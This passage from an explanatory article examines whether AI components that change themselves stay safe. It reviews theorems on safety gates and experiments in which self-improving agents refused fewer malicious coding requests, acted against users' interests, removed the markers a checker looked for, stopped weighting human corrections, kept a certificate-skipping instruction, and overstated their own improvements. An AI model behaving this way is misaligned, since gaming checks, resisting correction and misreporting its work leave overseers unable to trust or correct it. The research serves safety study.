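But the guarantee now covers only the bounded score, and the true score can fall while the bounded score rises. Consider a program that must get ten tasks right. Each new version gets one more task right within the time limit. In exchange, it speeds up one slow task and gets another one wrong:

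| Version | Right within the limit (bounded score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts every version by its own measure, yet after five changes the program does half as well as it did at the start. This is a very pure case of drift, because none of the versions refers to the gate or is designed to mislead it. The example is extreme because all of the first version's good work lies beyond the time limit. If the gate's tests covered most of the good work, much less could be lost.

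A longer test would reveal the loss at once. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest a short time limit for each round and occasional retests with a longer one. Nobody knows yet how fast the true score can fall when the component adapts to the retest schedule.

### Sound gates that miss improvements

The theorem rules out a gate that is both sound and complete, but either property is easy to get alone. A gate can be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. Only soundness matters for the safety argument. With a sound but incomplete gate, the company misses some improvements, but no accepted change puts a driver over ten hours.

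A more useful sound gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the gate can verify. The Gödel machine applies this rule to itself, though Löb's theorem poses a separate problem for it. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. Under their crude score, a proof that $q$ improves on $p$ must show that $p$ never outputs 1. Watching $p$ can't establish this while $p$ is still running, and no fixed set of axioms proves it in every case where it is true.

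We can't tell from "infinitely many" how much a company would lose in practice. The planner might also be able to rewrite a rejected improvement in a form that is easier to prove. Similarly, many compilers reject any program whose data types they can't verify, including some that would have run without error, and programmers learn to write code that passes.

### How caution limits progress

Most gates rely on statistical evidence instead of proof. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a March 2026 preprint, Arsenios Scrivens calculates how much improvement such a gate must give up to limit its total risk. He requires the rates at which the gate accepts unsafe changes to have a finite sum, so that the risk stays bounded, and the rates at which it accepts safe changes to have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops. The second condition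 rules out a gate that rejects everything, which would satisfy the first.

He considers a gate that sorts changes by some measured features, such as test scores. Let $\delta_n$ be the share of unsafe changes that it would accept at step $n$, and $g_n$ the share of safe ones. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in their features, then

$$g_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how much they overlap. The reason is that wherever the gate accepts some safe changes, it also lets in a few unsafe ones that look the same. It can reduce $\delta_n$ only by accepting a smaller range of features, and then it loses safe changes as well. In one of Scrivens's cases $\beta$ is 2/3 and $C$ is about 2.7. If the gate may accept 1 unsafe change in 1,000, it can accept at most 2.7 percent of the safe ones. At 1 in a million, the limit is 0.027 percent.

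Suppose the gate becomes stricter over time, with $\delta_n$ falling in proportion to $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1. The risks then have a finite sum, but the bound makes the sum of the $g_n$ finite too, so the expected number of accepted improvements is limited however long the system runs. This result does not cover some slower rates, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, for which the risks still have a finite sum and the best possible gate might satisfy both conditions.

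For a fixed number of steps, Scrivens gives an exact limit that has no such gap. His example has a million steps and a total risk budget of 1, which allows $\delta_n$ to be one in a million at each step. He assumes that the feature on which the gate relies follows a bell curve for safe changes and another for unsafe ones, with the same spread and with centres one standard deviation apart. The most that any gate of this kind can accept is then

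$$10^6 \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(10^{-6}) + 1\big) \approx 87$$

safe changes out of a million, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. He compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe.

Both figures depend heavily on their assumptions. With the centres three standard deviations apart, the same formula gives about 40,000 accepted changes, and with five it gives about 600,000, more than the proving gate. With a tenth of a standard deviation it gives fewer than two. Scrivens reports even smaller separations in three physical systems, so the formula would allow them almost no changes. But the separation depends on what the gate measures. Planned time per parcel hardly separates a planner that ignores snow from one that doesn't, whereas a comparison with real driving times in snow separates them almost perfectly.

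### A gate that proves small changes safe

The gate behind the figure of 500,000 works with a controller that steers a machine past obstacles. Engineers first verify one version, with settings $\theta_0$, in a fixed list of situations. They find the smallest distance $m$ that it keeps from any obstacle. They also need a number $L$, the furthest that the machine's path can move for each unit of change in the settings. The gate accepts new settings $\theta$ only if

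$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| < \frac{m}{L}$$

The path then moves by less than $m$, so the machine can't reach an obstacle in any of the listed situations. The accepted settings form a ball around the verified ones.

The courier company could use the same method if its planner changed only numerical settings. Suppose the verified planner overestimates every shift on its list by at least 12 minutes, and one unit of change alters any estimate by at most 4 minutes. Any planner less than 3 units away still meets its contract. Dropping the weather correction lowers one estimate by two hours, which puts the planner far outside the 3-unit ball. Thirty small reductions can't add up to an hour, because the gate measures each new version from the verified planner, not from the previous version.

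That protection also limits progress. The figure of 500,000 is based on the gate accepting half of all safe changes at every step, but in Scrivens's own tests it accepted 28.6 percent for a small controller and 35.2 percent for a language model. A component also can't change much inside one ball. Scrivens calculates that for a model with 7 billion parameters, the ball has room for about two training steps. After that, somebody has to verify a new centre, and the figure of 500,000 doesn't account for that work.

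In the test on GPT-2, a small language model, "safe" meant only that the model didn't become much worse at predicting text. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe by that standard, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it, all of which the gate would have rejected. $L$ was estimated by sampling and then multiplied by five for safety, so the guarantee holds only if the resulting value was high enough. For smaller systems, with up to 17,408 parameters, the value of $L$ is proved.

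Scrivens concludes that safety gates should verify changes instead of classifying them. The two approaches differ less than that suggests, because the ball is also a range within which the gate approves changes. His bound doesn't apply there because it assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, and the ball contains no unsafe changes. Verification therefore depends on finding such a range, which engineers can do only for properties that they can state precisely and prove, such as a distance or a number of minutes. His theorems also assume that changes vary continuously, as a model's weights do, so they may not apply to a component that edits its code or instructions. Both the paper and its companion, which contains most of the experiments, have a single author.

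### Keeping the test results meaningful

A statistical gate needs test results that predict how a new version will do on cases outside the test. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, examine when self-change destroys this connection. They divide self-change into five axes:

| Axis | What the component changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it learns | A new rule for when to stop training |
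| Representational | What it can express | More complicated formulas, or a memory of past cases |
| Architectural | How information flows through it | A separate planning module |
| Substrate | The machine and memory on which it runs | A move to a device with little memory |
| Metacognitive | How it picks and approves changes | A new rule for which edits to try |

Their standard for learning is that, given enough examples, the component will very probably predict almost as well as the best predictor in its family, whatever process produces the data. The family is the set of predictors the component could end up with. The family's capacity, or VC dimension, is the largest number of examples it can fit perfectly however they are labelled.

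Suppose a component sorts points on a line into two classes with a polynomial. With degree 9, it can fit any labels on ten points, so a perfect fit on those points is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly. If the component raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, each step looks justified by the evidence, but its capacity to fit arbitrary labels can outgrow the data. Wang and colleagues prove that learning in their sense remains possible if and only if the capacity of all the versions the component could reach, taken together, stays below some fixed limit. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because many low-capacity versions can together fit any labels.

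Their remedy is the Two-Gate rule. A new version must pass both of these tests:

1. Its error on a separate set of test cases must be lower than the old version's by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$.
2. It must belong to a family that the engineers fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most $K$.

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible difference between measured and true error for any member of that family. Even if the old version looks $\varepsilon$ worse than it is and the new one looks $\varepsilon$ better, the true gain is at least $\tau$. Because $\varepsilon$ covers the whole family at once, the chance of a mistake doesn't grow with the number of changes, and the engineers can reuse the same test cases. This holds only if the test results don't influence the choice of family or thresholds.

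Up to a constant factor, $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test cases and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error. With a capacity $K$ of 100, 10,000 cases and a 5 percent chance of error, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1, so a new version would have to reduce the error by more than 20 percentage points. With a million cases, the required reduction would be about 2 points. The rule also limits how many changes the gate can accept. If the first version's error is 20 percent, the best in the family is 5 percent, and $\tau$ is 1 point, the limit is at most 15 changes.

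Like the rule for fresh tasks, this one protects only average performance, and it depends on new cases coming from the same unchanging source as the test cases. A planner influences that source, because drivers record times only on the routes it chooses. Engineers also lack a good measure of capacity for large neural networks, which often predict well even when this kind of theory can't guarantee it. Wang and colleagues accept this and claim only that no general guarantee remains once capacity can grow freely.

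A component may pass both tests and still become harder to correct later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. As it edits its own update rule, the weight it gives to corrections shrinks towards zero. Its behaviour may look just as good as before, so a gate that tests only behaviour would accept every step. They propose testing how strongly a new version responds to correction. The courier company could give each new planner the same batch of snowy days and measure how far its estimates rise. This is a position paper with only a small synthetic study, but the problem it identifies applies to any component that can change how it learns.

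### Verifiers that verify verifiers

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-change. Suppose a procedure turns a program into its next version, and the result depends only on what the program does. Then whether the next version is as safe or unsafe as the original also depends only on what the program does. If this holds for some programs and not for others, no program can decide in every case whether it holds.

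He concludes that no algorithm can certify lasting safety unless the system has stopped changing its behaviour, but his own example shows that the theorem doesn't support this. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the self-change deletes every answer except one. A program known to be safe is therefore also known to become unsafe at the next change, and the only undecidable question is whether the present program is safe. Under some other procedures, the next version's safety is undecidable even when the present program is known to be safe, for instance if the next version works only when the present one would eventually finish an unrelated calculation. But engineers choose what a component may change, and if a planner can alter only the order of the stops, one proof covers every version.

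Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI system verify the first, a third verify the second, and so on does not solve the problem. A supervisor much simpler than the system it supervises can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, and the system may go wrong in the rest. A supervisor powerful enough to avoid this is itself a general, self-changing system, so the same theorem applies to it. In any finite chain of supervisors, nothing verifies the top one, so every certificate below it depends on something unverified. Even if the chain is infinite, the question does not become decidable at any level.

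This is a good argument against relying only on self-modifying AI systems to check one another. It doesn't cover a tower of supervisors that ends in something fixed, such as a proof checker, because the proof assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. A proof checker is a short program that engineers can examine line by line, and it can check proofs that it could never have found. It will reject many safe changes, but a gate can do that and still be sound. Somebody must still make sure that it checks the statement that matters, because a higher verifier can't do that for them.

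### From worst cases to real gates

These theorems rule out any single method that works for every program. They don't imply that a particular system is unsafe, or that engineers can't verify a particular change. Many of the programs in the proofs are artificial. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for any fixed plan of finite tests, there is a sequence of versions that passes every test and is unsafe throughout. Each version behaves well on exactly the inputs that the gate will check and badly on all others. To build this sequence, the component would need access to the tests beforehand. If the company picked its test cases at random after receiving each version, it would catch these versions almost immediately, but it would probably pass one that failed on only one route in a million.

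The worst cases matter in practice because a component that searches for whatever the gate accepts will tend to find the gate's errors, as the coding agent did when it removed the markers that its checker looked for. Even when a component proposes changes blindly, many of the changes that a fairly accurate gate accepts can be bad if good proposals are rare. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is good, and the gate accepts every good proposal and only 1 percent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 100 good changes and 99 bad ones, so almost half of the changes that go into use are bad. The 0.1 percent in the opening calculation therefore depends on the share of good proposals as well as on the gate. If the planner runs out of easy improvements and that share falls, the risk per accepted change rises even though the gate is as accurate as before.

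## Does safety decay when agents change themselves?

Experiments can measure how often real components propose bad changes and how long those changes stay in use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to four parts of an agent: its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the sequence of steps it follows to produce an answer. The paper calls self-change that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". Most of its tests compared an existing self-improving system with the same system before it had changed itself. These systems had kept whatever raised their task scores, and no gate had tested the changes for safety.

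Three of the systems faced the same safety benchmark, RedCode-Gen, which consists of 160 requests to write malicious software such as viruses and spyware. All three had become better at programming, and all three refused fewer of these requests:

| What changed | System and model | Programming score | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 19.9% → 31.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
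| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 46.0% → 60.0% | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | 81.6% → 93.3% | 36.3% → 5.6% |

The systems had practised only on ordinary programming tasks. Two of them refused only a third of the malicious requests at first, so they had less safety to lose than the figures may suggest. SE-Agent is more worrying because it initially refused almost all of them.

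### Training on self-made exercises

In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and then solves them. A program checks the solutions by running them, and the model trains on the results without any outside data. Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, one model's share of safe answers fell from 64.0 to 59.5 percent. That is only 18 more unsafe answers, which could be partly chance. But all four models got worse on all three general safety benchmarks, one of which has more than 21,000 requests, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

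Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers drifted down during training. This supports the view that safety losses accumulate, at least over those 200 steps, but it can't show whether the decline would have continued.

The exercises contained nothing harmful. When Shao and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate the correct solutions, its share of safe answers fell from 70.5 to 52.25 percent, compared with 63.5 percent after the original training. They suspect that pressure to perform well overwrites safety training that was already shallow. The comparison shows that the training method matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that pressure. A short round of new safety training raised the model that had fallen to 59.5 percent to 62.75, slightly below where it started.

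SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and mouse, learns from tasks that a second program sets at a suitable difficulty. On RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. Shao and colleagues measured this on 140 of the benchmark's 492 tasks, using the benchmark's own rules to decide what counted as unsafe.

The size of the rise is uncertain. A plain average of the ten task categories gives the same 39.5 percent before training but 53.3 percent after it, and the percentages imply that the number of scored cases per category changed between the two rounds. The rate of unsafe completions also moved in different directions across categories, rising from 18.2 to 71.4 percent for tasks involving phishing websites but falling from 44.4 to 12.5 percent for those involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep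 programs out.

An agent that completes more tasks of every kind will also complete more unsafe ones, and SEAgent's success rate in a word processor had risen from 4.4 to 31.8 percent. But greater competence doesn't fully explain the unsafe behavior, because after training the agent also stopped refusing harmful instructions. When a user asked it to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, the trained agent opened an image editor and started on the task.

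### Lessons from harmless work

SE-Agent, a different system from SEAgent, is a coding agent that turns its past attempts into written strategies. Shao and colleagues let it do this for three rounds on 50 software problems, then gave the model those strategies during the RedCode-Gen test. The agent carried out 33 of the test's 160 malicious requests (20.6 percent) with the strategies, up from 1 (0.6 percent) without them. Its weights had not changed, and everything in its memory came from repairing ordinary software.

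So an agent's readiness to refuse can change even when its model's weights stay the same. It is less clear why the strategies had this effect. Advice on getting code to work may make the model more willing to attempt any programming request, or any long text about programming might weaken its refusals. Comparing prompts with and without the strategies can't distinguish between these explanations. A short instruction to treat the memories only as reference material cut the attack success rate to 13.1 percent, and the agent solved just as many software problems as before. This suggests that the agent had been following its memories too closely.

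The kind of experience an agent stores also affects its safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that in simulated household tasks, attack success rose, sometimes unevenly, as agents stored records of harmful tasks they had carried out. Storing refusals kept attack success down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, so filling an agent's memory with refusals may make it refuse too much.

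An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory about what people want. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one run, an automated judge found that Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the company in 39 of the 40 cases, and GPT-5 in 14. Human judges disagreed with the automated judge on at most two cases per model. Without a memory, none of the seven models acted against those interests in any case. In one medical case, Gemini suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot, because reassurance had earned good ratings in the past.

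The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the cases show what a bad memory can do but not how often an agent would form one. In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent did form one while dealing with 100 customers in turn. Shao and colleagues gave it ten test questions after every tenth customer. Its safety was steady until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned that refunds please customers. This is only one run, but it shows that safety need not decay gradually, since regular tests over the first 50 rounds would have given no warning.

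### Mistakes that tools and workflows spread

To test the tools agents write, Shao and colleagues gave agents two similar tasks in a row. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an ordinary file archive, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second archive might contain a file whose path led outside the chosen folder, so that unpacking it would overwrite a system file. Across 25 such pairs and eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 percent of the time on average.

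This figure doesn't measure decay, because it doesn't compare these agents with agents that write every tool afresh. A carelessly written tool has the same flaws the first time it is used. Reuse matters because it puts tools in situations nobody designed them for. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, which was all that task required. The agent then used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

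Agents also accepted dangerous tools from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.28 percent of the 371 malicious samples. When explicitly told to assess whether each project was safe, it refused 69.0 percent. Much of the failure therefore came from not checking the projects for safety.

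The workflow result has a simple mechanism. AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise a model's coding work, and settled on a design that produces three independent answers and then chooses among them. Choosing helps with ordinary programming, but for malicious requests the selection step could prefer the more complete program to a harmless imitation. If each attempt refused independently with the original probability of 0.363, and one attempt that complied were enough, the new workflow would refuse with probability

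$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

The measured rate was 5.6 percent. The close match with the calculation may be a coincidence, since a model's three answers to the same request are hardly independent. Still, the calculation shows how a workflow can lose most of its refusals without any change to the model or any step that looks dangerous. Telling the selection step to avoid harmful answers only reduced the rate of successful attacks from 83.1 to 77.5 percent.

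### Why a known failure can stay in use

These tests end once they have found the damage. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens afterwards. A language model called the editor repeatedly rewrites a small program that decides whether an action is permitted. Each sequence of rewrites starts with a correct program. The editor itself never changes and has no control over the tests. A separate record of each program's actions shows both unauthorised actions and permitted work left undone, so a program can't succeed by refusing everything.

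Zhang and colleagues had three editors optimise programs over four generations, and each new version had to pass the full set of tests. A program could save money by remembering that a user had permission and checking again only when the user's access token changed. The researchers then added a rule that let someone withdraw permission at a higher level without changing the token. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now acted without permission. The original programs were still correct because they checked permission on every request.

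The courier company could run into the same problem if a new law counted the hours its drivers work for other firms. A planner that looked up each driver's full record for every shift would find those hours. A faster version that reread a record only when the company's own entries changed would miss them, even though it had passed every earlier test.

This strongly supports the lost-guarantee reading. The self-changes did not break the original specification, but they removed a useful behaviour that no test had measured, and the loss showed up when the rules changed. Self-change doesn't always cause such a loss. Programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often failed by blocking permitted work, and those optimised by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

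The system could keep a fault even after the new tests had revealed it. In another 48 histories, Zhang and colleagues used the archive and selection code of existing self-improvement systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. When stored scores determined which program ran, 22 unsafe programs stayed in use through 100 rounds of editing. Each of those archives already contained a correct program, but the scores were based on the old rules. In a matched comparison over 60 rounds, no programs were unsafe on the main tests when the scores were updated, though three of the 48 still failed on new combinations of events.

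When only the choice of program to edit depended on the current tests, 22 of the 72 programs in the first experiment remained unsafe to the end. When the choice of program to run depended on the current tests, no program remained unsafe on the main tests, even if the editor was still working from an unsafe program.

A failure can also persist when the rules stay the same. Let $w_{g-1}$ be the program in use, and let $A_g$ be the set of programs that pass the tests in generation $g$, chosen from $w_{g-1}$ and the new proposals. A common rule is

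$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best program in } A_g & \text{if } A_g \text{ is not empty} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if } A_g \text{ is empty} \end{cases}$$

The second line keeps the current program even if it has just failed. Zhang and colleagues gave two editors the same 42 faulty programs to repair. Every candidate failed the tests for 6 of the programs with GPT-5.6 Sol and for 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the current program left all 14 cases unsafe, whereas going back to the original made all of them safe. Both outcomes follow directly from the rules, but the cases show that even capable editors sometimes produce no candidate that passes.

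A sound gate can therefore still leave the courier company with a planner that produces illegal shifts, because soundness concerns only the changes the gate accepts, and here the fault is in the version already running. The company also needs a rule for what to run when every candidate fails. It might go back to an older planner that passes the current tests, or stop planning automatically.

The starting point for repairs also mattered. Other editors worked on the same 42 faulty programs for six generations. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editors had worked from the current version, compared with only 1 when they had worked from the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, while another editor, Devstral 2, repaired all its programs either way.

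More self-improvement will not necessarily remove a bad change. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the system that can rewrite how it improves itself. Some test tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had signed. To complete those tasks, the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Presumably nothing in the clean tasks penalized the instruction enough for it to be removed.

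### Runs that improved and stayed safe

Zhang and colleagues also provide the best counter-evidence. Their largest experiment ran 288 combinations of task, editor, cost and random seed for 12 generations each. With full testing from the start, every final program was fully correct, and the average cost of running the programs fell by more than 43 percent. The results were just as good when the system replaced a failed program with an earlier one that passed the current tests, or paused if there was none. The savings don't account for the cost of testing, which could exceed them if the company used each version only briefly.

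This is evidence against the necessity reading for components behind a good gate. With weaker testing, failures were rare in tasks about login sessions and file access. But in tasks about user consent, where full testing began only in the fourth generation, 33.3 percent of the programs were safe at the end when the editor always worked on the latest version, compared with 90.3 percent when it worked on the original. Anthropic's question of whether misalignment grows or shrinks from one generation to the next may therefore have no single answer, since the trend here depended on the tests and on which version was edited.

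The conditions were favourable. Each history began with a correct program, the tests were accurate for the situations they covered, and a program can check permission exactly. A company that starts with a flawed planner and incomplete tests couldn't expect the same result.

Self-directed work can also improve safety if safety is part of the score. Anthropic's automated researchers were searching for safer behaviour, unlike the agents in Shao and colleagues' tests, and they improved small models on all ten alignment failures they worked on.

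### Can a component judge its own progress?

A free component must judge for itself whether a change is an improvement. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models write their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model wrote a draft, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or kept working. It could also declare that no further change was worthwhile. Stroganov told the models to improve themselves in some runs and to make themselves happier in others, and gave them no goal in the rest. Each model had three runs under each condition, for a total of 54.

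Most runs had a limit of 20 versions. Both Claude models stopped on their own every time, usually within a few versions. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine runs. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run go past the limit, and it reached version 101 without stopping. Models that rejected more of their own drafts generally stopped sooner, though Gemini 3 Pro was an exception.

Stroganov then checked whether the changes had helped, using a sample from the runs whose goal was improvement. For each sampled change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, running under the old prompt, judged the two answers without knowing which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it stayed the same. The last three columns show how many comparisons went each way:

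| Model | Runs that stopped by choice | Drafts rejected | New better | Old better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

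GPT-4o described its changes as remarkable, but none of the 20 sampled had a detectable effect. One mostly replaced adjectives, such as "Innovative" with "Pioneering". GPT-5.1 more often made its answers worse, as its prompts grew from about 800 to 2,400 words. Even the Claude models' success came mostly from the first version they wrote. Of their six later changes, two helped, two hurt and two made no clear difference.

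These results are a concern for free components, because a component that can't recognise an empty change may not recognise a harmful one either. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' explanations and notes and found no case where a model considered whether a good test result might be luck. However, there are few comparisons, and each relies on a single answer per prompt and a judge from the same model. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might judge their changes better or might only defend them more convincingly.

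The runs contain some reassuring evidence about goals. Words for honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, even in the run of 101 versions. When models had no set goal, none of their 134 prompts contained words about domination, manipulation or seeking power. Every mention of harm was about avoiding or refusing it.

But these are word counts, which can stay stable while much else changes. In one run whose goal was happiness, GPT-4o's prompt had lost every reference to being an AI by the tenth version. Stroganov notes that the analysis covers the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The courier planner could likewise keep the word "safety" in every version of its instructions while its estimates left out the effect of snow.

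A clinical study shows that a system can fail badly when it relies on the wrong measure. The Clinical Augmented Intelligence group at Massachusetts General Hospital built Pythia, a program that repeatedly refines its own instructions for finding symptoms in clinical text. According to the group's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the program's sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, swung between 100 percent and zero from one version to the next. The swings were worse for rarer symptoms. Shortness of breath occurred in 23 percent of cases, chest pain in 12 percent, and brain fog from long COVID in 3 percent.

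For brain fog, the program reached 95 percent accuracy without finding a single case. Out of 1,000 patients, about 30 would have the symptom. Missing all 30 and raising 20 false alarms would make 50 errors, or 95 percent accuracy. A program that predicted no brain fog for every patient would score 97 percent. The symptom's rarity probably also makes the measurements unstable. A test set of 200 patients would contain about six with brain fog, so finding one more or one fewer would change the measured sensitivity by about 17 percentage points.

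CLAI first tried having a second AI agent watch the process and correct it, but this made the swings larger. When the program found too few cases, the agent pushed it to find more, and the program overshot. Letting the process finish and having another agent choose the best version from the whole run did work. The chosen version beat word lists written by experts by 7 percent on chest pain and by 331 percent on brain fog. The second figure is a relative gain, so its importance depends on how well the expert lists did.

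Choosing a version afterwards only works if none of them acts on real patients while the process is running. It also requires a good measure, since accuracy would have favoured a version that found no cases. CLAI is looking for criteria beyond the F1 score on its development data. The F1 score combines the share of real cases a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that even a score from a suitable measure may no longer be valid by the time someone chooses.

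CLAI concludes that active correction can do more harm than passive selection. It tested only one kind of guiding agent on three symptoms, so it doesn't show that outside correction generally makes things worse. But its results do show that adding a second AI system to supervise the first is not automatically a safeguard.

### From short experiments to working systems

Most of these runs were short. SE-Agent collected strategies for three rounds, AFlow searched for 20, and Zhang and colleagues' largest experiment lasted 12 generations. A planner that rewrites itself every night would pass 12 generations in under two weeks. Safety might level off after an early fall or get much worse later. Stroganov's run was longer, at 101 versions, but it changed only a prompt, and nobody measured whether the model became more willing to do harm.

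The benchmarks are also narrower than a specification. A route planner may never be asked to write a virus, so a lower refusal rate might not matter to the courier company. The planner could also refuse as reliably as before and still fail to account for snow. The more useful finding for the company is that a search for better performance can change behaviour that its score doesn't cover. The coding agent that disabled its checker and the proof that a bounded score can rise while the true score falls both support this finding.

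Shao and colleagues tested systems without safety gates, so their results are most relevant to free components and don't show how much safety a gated system would lose. Zhang and colleagues studied gates directly, but only for programs that handle permissions. Pu and colleagues report that another recent survey found little evidence on whether agents can repair a safety failure and keep the repair in later versions.

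All the failures described here happened in experiments, and none of these studies traces an accident in a working system to a self-change. In several incidents in 2026, agents at AI laboratories acted outside their permitted scope, but an agent can do that without changing itself. To attribute such an incident to self-change, investigators would need a record of what the agent had changed about itself and evidence that its earlier version would have behaved differently.
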